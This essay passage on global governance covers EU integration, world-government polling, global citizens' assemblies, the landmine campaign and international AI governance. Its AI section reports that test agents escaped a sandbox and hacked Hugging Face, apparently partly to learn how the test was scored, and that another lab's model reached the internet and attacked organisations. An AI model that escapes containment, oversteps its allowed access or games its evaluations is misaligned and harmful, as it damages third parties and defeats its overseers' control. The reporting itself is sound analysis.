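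The evidence counts against the strict no-demos thesis. Europeans have accepted a common currency, common courts and even common debt without becoming one people. But Habermas was too hopeful about how much solidarity would follow. The joint borrowing of 2020 was large, yet it needed every government's consent. When a majority tried to share out refugees without unanimous consent, some countries refused.

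### What the rest of the world could copy

The Union's history suggests that states can create common institutions before they have a common people. They can start with a narrow field, as European states did with coal and steel in 1951, and add powers when a crisis shows that the existing ones are too weak. Joint purchasing, majority votes on limited subjects and rulings that national courts enforce could all work outside Europe. But the Union had several advantages that the world as a whole lacks.

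The European Union's members are fairly rich, and the income gaps between them are not extreme. Average income in Bulgaria, one of the poorest members, is about two thirds of the Union's average after adjusting for prices, while in Burundi it is less than a twentieth of the world average. A world authority that tried to narrow gaps as large as Burundi's would need far larger transfers than the ones Austria and the Netherlands resisted in 2020.

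Countries must also be democracies with independent courts before they can join the Union. This requirement helps enforce European law, which works mainly through national judges whom their own governments obey. In many undemocratic states, a ruling against the government would have no effect. Poland's dispute with the Union was so serious because it concerned the independence of its national judges.

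Western Europe could also integrate without first solving the problem that defeated the Baruch plan, because the United States protected it and most member states were allies in NATO. Even with that protection, the French parliament rejected a plan for a common European army in 1954, and France later built its own nuclear weapons. The Union has never had to persuade hostile nuclear powers to disarm, and no outside power could protect the whole world while its governments tried to integrate.

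The Union has outsiders, too. Weiler accepts that belonging to a group means that others do not belong, but he denies that members must look down on them. Habermas thinks Europeans can define themselves partly against their own past, by remembering what nationalism led to, which is the kind of contrast Abizadeh had in mind. But Habermas also wanted the Union to settle its borders. Europe Direct's *EU-wide survey* (2026), a July report on another European Parliament survey, reports that 75 percent of Europeans called the Union a place of stability in a troubled world, and 58 percent were pessimistic about the world's future. Part of the Union's appeal is that it offers protection from what happens elsewhere.

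The vaccine purchases also left some countries outside. In January 2021, when doses were scarce, the Commission began requiring permission to export them, and in March Italy used the rule to block a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia.

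## Asking the world's public: surveys and citizens' assemblies

Nobody in Australia had a say in whether Italy could stop that shipment. The philosopher John Dewey called people in this position a public. *The Public and Its Problems* (Dewey, 1927) treats dealings between two people as private if the results concern only them. But if the results have serious and lasting effects on others, those others share an interest in controlling what the two do, and that interest makes them a public. Scattered individuals cannot exercise such control, so they need officials to do it for them. Dewey thinks of a state as a public that has such officials.

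A public can therefore exist before its members know about it. In a chapter on the "eclipse of the public", Dewey argues that industry and trade had spread the indirect effects of people's actions so widely that those affected could no longer tell who else was. Beck's nursing mother near Munich, for example, shares an interest with everyone who eats food from the same fields, but she does not know who they are, and no official works for them as a group.

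The journalist Walter Lippmann had recently argued that the public should not help to decide policy, because the issues were too remote from people's lives and their opinions too easy to manipulate. Dewey replied that people lacked a community more than they lacked information. Pollsters, protest movements and organisers of citizens' assemblies have since tried to find a worldwide public.

### What people tell pollsters

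In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, by telephone or face to face, whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. According to Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*, 69 percent said they would, and another 6 percent would have given less. The share willing to give averaged 78 percent in the poorest fifth of countries and 62 percent in the richest fifth. Across the whole survey, 89 percent wanted their own government to do more.

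The interviewers also asked people to guess how many of 100 compatriots would pay. The average guess was 43, and people guessed too low in all 125 countries. These low guesses matter because many people contribute only if they expect others to. Someone whose guess was 10 points higher was 4.6 points more likely to be willing to pay. If correcting people's guesses had the same effect, closing the 26-point gap between guessed and actual willingness would win over another 12 percent of the world. That is probably too optimistic, since people who would pay may assume that others resemble them. The guesses also concerned only compatriots. A Kenyan may learn that other Kenyans are willing to pay and still doubt that Americans are, and doubts about foreigners do more harm to climate treaties.

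For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), Ghassim and Pauli asked about 42,000 people in 17 countries whether they favoured a world government. The surveys ran online between 2017 and 2021, and the countries together have 54 percent of the world's population. Ghassim and Pauli randomly assigned respondents to groups and gave each group a different description of a world government. Some people read no details. Others read that citizens everywhere would take part through free and fair elections or in other ways, or that the government would deal only with global issues and leave the rest to national governments. The table gives the percentage in favour.

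| Description of the world government | Each country counts equally | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48 | 58 |
| Democratic | 67 | 71 |
| Limited to global issues such as climate change | 66 | 69 |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69 | 72 |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 72 | 74 |

Because respondents were randomly assigned what to read, the added details almost certainly caused the extra support. Many people seem to dislike the phrase "world government" more than the institution its modern advocates have in mind.

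The United States was the only country where most respondents rejected every version. There, 55 percent opposed even the most popular version, the democratic government limited to global issues. Support for that version was next lowest in Russia, at 56 percent. Support tended to be higher in countries that were populous, poor, weak or unfree. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people there may hope to gain influence or freedom, and that citizens of powerful countries may fear losing their advantages. A majority of the world's people might therefore agree on such a government, but the two countries with most of the world's nuclear weapons would be among the hardest to persuade.

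The support is also weaker than the totals suggest. Of the 69 percent who favoured the democratic government limited to global issues, 28 points came from people who only "somewhat" supported it. In South Korea, 76 percent were in favour, but just 8 percent strongly so. Online surveys in Kenya or India also mostly miss people without internet access. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* found that most people in the same 17 countries do not regard the way the world is governed as highly undemocratic. They may like the idea of a world government when a pollster describes one, but not feel that they need it.

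People want international rules for artificial intelligence too, but they are less sure who should write them. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Seventy percent thought AI needed regulation, and about three quarters wanted international law to play a part. In the spring of 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union, but only 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent China, the two countries that are home to most of the companies building the strongest AI systems.

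### What a stated preference leaves out

These surveys, like the European polls on uniting against global threats, did not ask people to accept a decision that went against them. They also asked about one proposal at a time, so they cannot show how people would rank several, which is what one would need to know to check for the majority cycles that worried List and Koenig-Archibugi.

People may also give answers that make them look generous. The economist Adrien Fabre and his colleagues tested this with the Global Climate Scheme, a plan in which companies worldwide would buy permits to emit carbon dioxide and every adult on earth would receive an equal share of the money. A typical American would lose about 85 dollars a month. About three quarters of people in four Western European countries and just over half of Americans said they supported the plan.

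To test whether people sincerely supported the scheme, the researchers gave some respondents a list of policies and others the same list with the scheme added, then asked only how many policies they supported. Respondents didn't have to reveal their opinion of any single policy, so they had no reason to pretend. *Public International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (2025) reports that this test gave no sign of people overstating their support, and that six in ten respondents preferred a political programme that included the scheme. Yet politicians in these countries hardly ever discuss such ideas.

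The results suggest that the support is sincere, but sincere opinions can change during a campaign. In early May 2021, a poll found that about 60 percent of Swiss voters favoured a law that would raise the cost of petrol and flights. Opponents pointed out that Switzerland produces about a thousandth of the world's emissions and said the law would be expensive and useless. Six weeks later, 51.6 percent voted against it. In a world referendum on Fabre's scheme, opponents in every country could make a similar argument.

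### Bringing the world together to talk

A survey records what people think when they are asked without preparation. Organisers of deliberative experiments want to know what people would think after studying a question and discussing it with others who disagree.

The Danish Board of Technology ran the first worldwide attempt, World Wide Views on Global Warming, on a single day in September 2009. About 4,000 people met in 38 countries. Local partners recruited roughly 100 people for each meeting and tried to match the population in age, sex and education, though few used a strict lottery. Everyone received the same information in a local language, talked in small groups and voted on the same questions. About nine in ten wanted governments to reach a climate deal in Copenhagen that December, but the summit ended with a short political accord and no binding targets.

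This format needed few interpreters and was fairly cheap for the partners, who mostly had to find their own money. In 2015 the organisers repeated it with about 10,000 people in 76 countries, this time with the UN climate secretariat as a partner. But people discussed the questions only with others in the same room, so they never had to answer participants in other countries. The organisers also generally recorded votes only at the end, so nobody can say how far the discussion had changed anyone's mind.

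The American political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to measure such changes. Researchers survey a random sample, invite some of the respondents to a meeting with balanced briefing papers and experts, and then repeat the questions. In May 2009 Europolis, a project funded largely by EU research money, brought 348 people from all 27 member states to Brussels for three days. Interpreters translated between more than twenty languages. The share of participants who planned to vote for a Green party in the following month's European election rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the wider electorate showed no such swing.

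In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, paid for a much larger poll on how to deal with bullying in virtual reality. Fishkin's group at Stanford ran it online for more than 6,000 people in 32 countries, using software to moderate the discussions. Meta could act on the results itself, but it had chosen the question and promised only to consider the results.

### The global assemblies of 2021 and 2026

Citizens' assemblies meet for longer than deliberative polls and write recommendations. The first global one, in 2021, had 100 members. Its organisers used a computer to pick points on a map, with more points where more people lived. Local organisations then found candidates near each point, and a second draw produced a group that matched the world's population in age, gender, ethnicity and income, according to *Global Assembly demands climate action*. One member was Mulki Devi, a farmer from the Indian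 state of Bihar. In the organisers' own account (Global Assembly, 2022), she described crops rotting in the fields as the heat and rain changed, and said that people who suffer most from climate change should have a place in the decisions.

The members spent 68 hours online over eleven weeks, from 7 October to 18 December. They did not need to speak English or own a computer, because a local host sat with them, interpreted and handled the technology. They wrote a declaration calling on governments to keep to the Paris Agreement, and some of them read it out at the climate conference in Glasgow on 1 November. That was about a third of the way through the assembly, which continued after the negotiations had ended.

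*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation of the project, says it aimed to set a precedent for bringing ordinary people into negotiations between states. Mellier and Wilson (2023), in *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, wanted to make the assembly permanent so that citizens could take part in long-term decisions.

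At the COP30 climate conference in November 2025, the Brazilian presidency announced a "Citizens' Track" that would connect a permanent global assembly with thousands of local ones. The announcement, *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (PR Newswire, 2025), promised ordinary citizens "a direct, formal role" in international climate policy.

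The next assembly, on food and climate, had 105 members from about 60 countries. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) explains that the organisers again drew points on a map, but gave slightly more weight to the regions that climate change threatens most. The members met for 14 three-hour sessions between January and March 2026, in groups arranged by time zone. They had local hosts and were paid for their time. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action* contains their recommendations on how people should grow, share, eat and use food.

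Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* describes the recommendations as perspectives to support discussion "at all levels", from villages to global negotiations. This is much less than a direct, formal role. The next climate conference, in Antalya, devoted its first day to food, agriculture and health, but governments did little about food systems, according to Gustin's *A Disappointing UN Climate Summit Concludes With Little Action on Food Systems* (2026). The Citizens' Track had given the assembly a channel to the negotiations, but no government had to respond to it.

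### Can 105 people stand for eight billion?

The obvious objection to these assemblies is that they are small. Suppose organisers could draw 105 people at random from the whole world. If 60 percent of humanity favoured a proposal, its supporters would be a minority in the assembly in only about one draw in fifty, but if 52 percent favoured it, they would be a minority in about a third of draws. About a third of assemblies would also have no member from a group that makes up 1 percent of humanity, some 80 million people. Real assemblies represent the world better than a random draw would on characteristics that organisers can balance, such as age and gender, but worse on any that influence who agrees to spend forty hours in online meetings.

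Global Citizens' Assembly replies that mass participation is not the aim and that a small group can have a better conversation. This is a good answer if the members look for arguments and workable compromises, as a jury does, but not if their conclusions are presented as the opinion of the whole world. An assembly of this size can show that farmers in Bihar and office workers in Berlin can agree on something, but it cannot settle a close question on behalf of everyone else.

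The philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised a difficulty that a larger sample would not remove. Assembly members change their minds because they learn things, and the more they learn, the less they resemble the people they are supposed to represent. It is unclear why a voter who never heard the arguments should accept their conclusion. Fishkin would answer that the result shows what the public would think if it could consider the matter properly. That may be true, but most people never get that chance, and a government that followed the assembly could still lose the next election.

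In Ireland, a citizens' assembly prepared a decision that the whole electorate then made. In 2017, 99 citizens chosen by lot recommended that parliament legalise abortion. The country debated the question for a year, and 66 percent of voters then agreed to lift the constitutional ban. A global assembly could not put its question to a vote in this way, because there is no global electorate.

Critics also object that whoever organises an assembly decides what it discusses. In 2021 the members had to consider how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively, which left little room for anyone who doubted that there was a crisis. The 2026 question, about what changes, "if any", people should make, was more open. But the organisers chose food as the topic partly because Brazil, whose government held the presidency of the talks, is a major food producer. They also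 write that the members deliberated "until they reached consensus", although they deny on the same page that they aimed to force one. An agreed text does not show readers which members gave way or why.

Every parliament has somebody who sets its agenda, so the fact that citizens' assemblies do too is a reason to design them better rather than abandon them. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, since 2019. The council picks the topics for later assemblies, and the regional parliament must debate their recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any. A global assembly could set up a similar council right away, but its recommendations would be guaranteed a response only if some authority agreed to give one.

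This lack of power is the most serious objection. John Dryzek, a political theorist, and two colleagues argued in 2011 that it might also be an advantage, because undemocratic governments that would never permit a global election might tolerate an assembly chosen by lot. They may well be right, but such governments would presumably tolerate the assembly because they could ignore it. The organisers hope that a permanent assembly would gradually become harder to ignore, much as the European Parliament gained powers it did not have at first. But the governments behind the European Parliament had already agreed to make laws together, and its members could claim that people had voted for them. Supporters of a Citizens' Track on AI now want to attach similar citizens' assemblies to the UN's talks on AI.

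### Campaigns that cross borders

Protest movements form without anyone having to convene them. They also form a common will more easily than a random sample of the public does, because people who disagree with them don't join. An organised movement is therefore a political subject in the full sense, but it never includes everybody.

The campaign against landmines shows how such a movement can change the law. In 1992 six organisations, some of which cleared mines from fields or treated people who had lost limbs, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Governments were already discussing mines under an older treaty on conventional weapons, but they worked by consensus, and in May 1996 they agreed only on new restrictions. The campaigners wanted a complete ban and had been looking for governments that wanted one too.

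That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other diplomats by inviting them to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of the following year. The campaign supplied evidence and draft language, and its members pressed their own governments. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for its mines in Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December, 122 governments signed the ban.

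Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though new wars have since raised the number again. The campaign succeeded partly because mines were cheap weapons of limited value to most armies, and because each country that gave them up made some people safer whatever the great powers did. Support also depended on governments feeling secure. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left the treaty because they fear a Russian invasion, and their citizens mostly seem to accept that reason.

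Climate protesters have mobilised far more people with less effect on the negotiations. In September 2019 several million joined school strikes and marches in more than 150 countries. Governments met in Madrid that December and postponed most of the difficult decisions. In 2026 about 5,000 people marched through Antalya at the opening of a Peoples' Climate Summit, held alongside the official talks, according to bianet's *Peoples' Climate Summit opens with global climate march in Antalya* (2026). Haberler's *Antalya'da Halkların İklim Zirvesi fosil yakıtlardan bağlayıcı çıkış çağrısı yaptı* (2026) reports that they demanded a fair and binding exit from fossil fuels. The final draft of the failed Antalya Pact did not mention fossil fuels, according to Democracy Now!'s *A Shameful Failure* (2026). The organisers of the Peoples' Climate Summit rejected the outcome, bianet's *COP31* (2026) reports.

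A bigger march would probably not have changed this. Because the climate talks work by consensus, protesters have to persuade even the most reluctant government, and several oil exporters do not allow protests at home. The campaigners for world government had the same problem with Moscow in the 1940s. The marchers in Antalya could not speak for all the world's peoples either. Their declaration also called for an end to the expansion of nuclear power, which many other people worried about the climate want to speed up.

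Some campaigners are now trying the route that worked for landmines. More than 25 countries are developing a separate treaty to phase out fossil fuels, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign's own page, *COP31*. They plan to meet in July 2027, with Tuvalu and Ireland as joint chairs, and the campaign hopes they will move towards a formal mandate to negotiate. A government that joined the landmine ban could clear its own fields, but Tuvalu has no oil or coal production to phase out, and the United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia are not in the group.

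## Advanced artificial intelligence

Far fewer countries build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems than produce oil, so fewer would need to sign an agreement to limit them. These systems can write software, help with scientific research and work as agents, planning and acting towards a goal with little supervision. People could use them to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons, and the companies that build them could lose control of them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that cases in which they did not are accumulating.

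### Few makers, many users

In some respects AI is a typical diffuse risk. A cyberattack can start in one country and shut down hospitals in another. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and no government can watch them all. Copying is even harder to control. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and some companies publish theirs for anyone to download and adapt. People can then remove the safeguards against misuse, and the company can neither see this nor stop it. Manufacturers cannot control CFCs once they reach the air either, but CFCs eventually break down, while copies of weights need not.

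Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, which is concentrated in two countries. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15 percent and the rest of the world had 10. Institutions in the two countries produced 94 of that year's 107 notable models, and private companies made 91 percent of the total. The supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to make them. Each has at least 80 percent of its market. The supercomputer figures show where the machines are, though their users may be elsewhere, and leave out any machines kept secret. But even if the figures are far off, the AI industry does not have thousands of important producers.

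The number of companies building advanced AI matters because everyone's safety depends on all of them being careful. Suppose, for illustration, that each leading company has a 2 percent chance every year of releasing something catastrophic. With two companies, the yearly risk is about 4 percent, and if one of them halves its own risk, the yearly risk falls to about 3 percent. With ten companies, the yearly risk is about 18 percent, and one company halving its own risk lowers it by less than a percentage point.

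A few executives or officials can stop a dangerous model while it is still in a company's data centre, but nobody can recall its weights once they are public.

### The scientific panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments would discuss it. The panel has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

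The members wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks and published it on 1 July. A full report is due in 2027. They made no recommendations and left out military uses of AI, which the Assembly's resolution excludes. At the launch a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why they had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. He had in mind a case from June, when the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make the American company Anthropic switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. The department had only just allowed them back.

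According to the United Nations' transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that the prescribing would happen the following week, when governments were due to meet in Geneva. Scientists who assess the ozone layer also leave policy to governments, but those governments have a treaty they can vote to tighten, and nobody in Geneva had a comparable power.

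Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the panel on other grounds in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and a fund started by the founder of eBay) but does not disclose the amounts or conditions. It has not published its members' financial interests, and its secretariat belongs to a UN office that has its own policies to promote. The panel criticises companies for testing their own products, yet it relies heavily on evidence from those companies. Its mandate is to record disagreement as well as consensus, but its report presents a broad consensus. Tucker and colleagues do not claim that anyone has captured the panel, nor are they hostile to the idea of one, since Dignum served on the UN body that proposed it.

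Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people had to accept what went into it. Their agreement makes its warnings more credible, but a government preparing for a catastrophe would also want to know what fifteen of the forty fear, and why the others do not.

Independence from governments also has a drawback. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI panel could shape global governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more influence over nominations, which rich countries fiercely opposed. Governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. That slows the work and can weaken the wording, but governments cannot easily disown what they have approved, whereas none has approved what the new report says about AI.

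Bengio also led a separate assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with more than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich states). The two reports largely agree on the dangers, but Bengio helped lead both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

### All 193 states in Geneva

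The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international forum on AI to include all 193 UN member states, along with companies, scientists and campaigners. By a UN count, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the other major discussions of how to govern AI.

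Six months of consultation produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, meaning help with computers, training and institutions. Most other groups, including campaigners and researchers, put safety first.

In List and Koenig-Archibugi's terms, the participants lacked meta-agreement, or agreement about what the issue was. Some thought the main question was how to share a valuable technology, and others thought it was how to survive it. The governments' choice is understandable, because a minister in a country without an AI company cannot make a Californian model safer but can ask for data centres and scholarships. The two aims also overlap, because a country without its own experts has to take a foreign company's word that a model is safe. The United Nations panel notes that even the governments of most rich countries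 lack the technical staff they need.

The Dialogue could not settle the matter, since its task is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel has a three-year term, so it may outlast the forum it was meant to inform. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

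### Shanghai and Washington

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and that the organisation is outside the UN system. The agreement promises AI that is beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

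Xinhua, China's state news agency, went further the next day with an article headlined *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Fewer than one in six of the world's states had signed, so Schmitt's warning about states that speak for humanity seems apt. But China also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, help of a kind governments had asked for in the UN consultation. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and said that every nation needed a seat at the table.

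The main American-led grouping, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there supporting AI that promotes growth. Neither text was mainly about catastrophic risk. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and the Chinese organisation in July, so a small country can apparently still belong to both camps.

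The United States and China have also begun to talk to each other about AI. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments' texts were almost identical, except that the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the Chinese government called it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would also share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

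A channel for reporting AI incidents could keep the United States and China from mistaking an accident for an attack. Without one, if an American company's AI agents got loose and damaged a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had ordered it. A Chinese expert quoted in aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue* warns of this kind of mistake, and thinks the two countries should cooperate on such narrow problems because a sweeping agreement is "unrealistic". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) advises in its full title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and it did not limit the number of nuclear weapons.

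The United States and China have so far found it hard to form habits of cooperation on AI. Their officials first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent mostly diplomats and political officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries at the time of the report, and notes that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington.

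Trump and Xi may have reached a second understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America could not find this in any written statement from the talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation.

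### Promises in Washington and law in Brussels

Trump prefers to deal with the companies directly. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will be in place before they have those standards to check against.

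The European Union relies on law. Its AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to be open about how the models work, and requires the makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the Union and fine the company up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide sales. The law covers any company that offers its models in the Union, which gives Europeans some indirect influence over models built in California. But the Union has postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI by 16 months.

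| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states | Discussion, informed by the scientific panel |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Cooperation on developing and governing AI |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Coordination of supply chains |
| US–China dialogue | 2 states | Exchange of views and an incident channel |
| White House accord | AI companies and the US government | Voluntary safety teams and audits |
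| EU AI Act | 27 states | Binding rules, inspections and fines |

The largest forum has the least power, and only the European law gives a public authority a formal right to punish a company. The American government can also compel companies, and in June it forced Anthropic to suspend models for 18 days, which cut off users everywhere. That same month, Trump had signed an order that described early government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and lifted the suspension at their own discretion, without a procedure set out in law.

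### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents whose hacking skills it was testing had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In August METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

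The nursing mother in Beck's example could not trace the chemicals in her milk to anyone in particular. In this case, everybody soon knew which company's agents had done the damage, but it was much less clear who had authority over the company.

METR could explain what had happened, but as a non-profit it has no power to demand documents or order changes and depends on companies to cooperate. California has that kind of power. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit may lead to damages or new safeguards, but probably not soon, and California's officials answer to Californians.

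Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office had already asked both companies for more information in October, because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation in the Union.

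The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the affair as the first real test of the rules. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers who disagree are right, the Union has regulated AI as a product, although some of the danger arises before there is a product to sell.

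No international body had the authority to investigate. The companies chose how to run their tests, and public authorities began to ask formal questions months later. As the United Nations panel observes, safety largely depends on developers' goodwill when no one else is required to test their systems.

### Calls for a prohibition

Thousands of people have asked governments to go further. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies continued to develop AI.

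The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its suggested prohibitions included AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance using AI, and systems that copy themselves without human permission. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations signed it. Ressa announced it at the United Nations.

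A month later the Future of Life Institute published another statement, on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform humans at nearly every mental task. It called for a prohibition on building such systems until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

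People with so little in common rarely sign the same text, which suggests that fear of AI can bring political opponents together. But the statement does not specify which public would have to support superintelligence, or how anyone would establish that it does. The term itself has also become ambiguous, because the American government now uses "Super Intelligence" for everything from chatbots to translation software.

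Less than a month before the Red Lines campaign's deadline, governments have not reached the agreement it called for. The closest they have come is Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons, which predates the campaign and covers only one of its concerns. Bengio and Ressa have become co-chairs of a panel that is not allowed to call for red lines or any other measure.

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could not easily copy the ban on landmines, which succeeded without the great powers. If every country except the United States and China banned superintelligence, the ban would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest supercomputers.

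### Settling it among the few

That last figure is also the best argument for leaving the matter to a few states and companies. Two governments could stop most of the dangerous work without the consent of 191 others, any of which might delay or dilute an agreement. The superpowers limited their nuclear arsenals this way. Because AI changes within months, speed matters more than it did with CFCs.

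But the few would have to want an agreement, and each government hopes to gain from being ahead. The dispute over who gives up what first, which helped to defeat the Baruch plan, could therefore return, this time over data centres instead of uranium plants. An incident channel avoids this dispute because neither side gives up an advantage, but a limit on the strongest models would raise it. The companies give up little under the voluntary audits in Washington, and the accord includes no Chinese equivalent of them.

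The opposing view is that such an agreement, even if it worked, would leave most of those affected without a say. Officials in Washington and Beijing might prevent a catastrophe and still neglect everyone else's problems. For example, models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little digital text than in English, and neither government has a strong reason to prioritize this. The two might also use safety to justify keeping other countries from catching up. Miller might reply that outsiders need only fair consideration, but the governments responsible for giving it would also be competing for the profits.

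The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, also rejects the UN route. It argues that reports leave technology companies' power intact, and that change comes from people who organise and resist. Those people would at least know whom to oppose, and Malm and Hornborg thought the same was true of climate change. But a movement strong enough to change American law would probably have to consist largely of American voters, so people in Nairobi or Dhaka would again depend on another country's politics.

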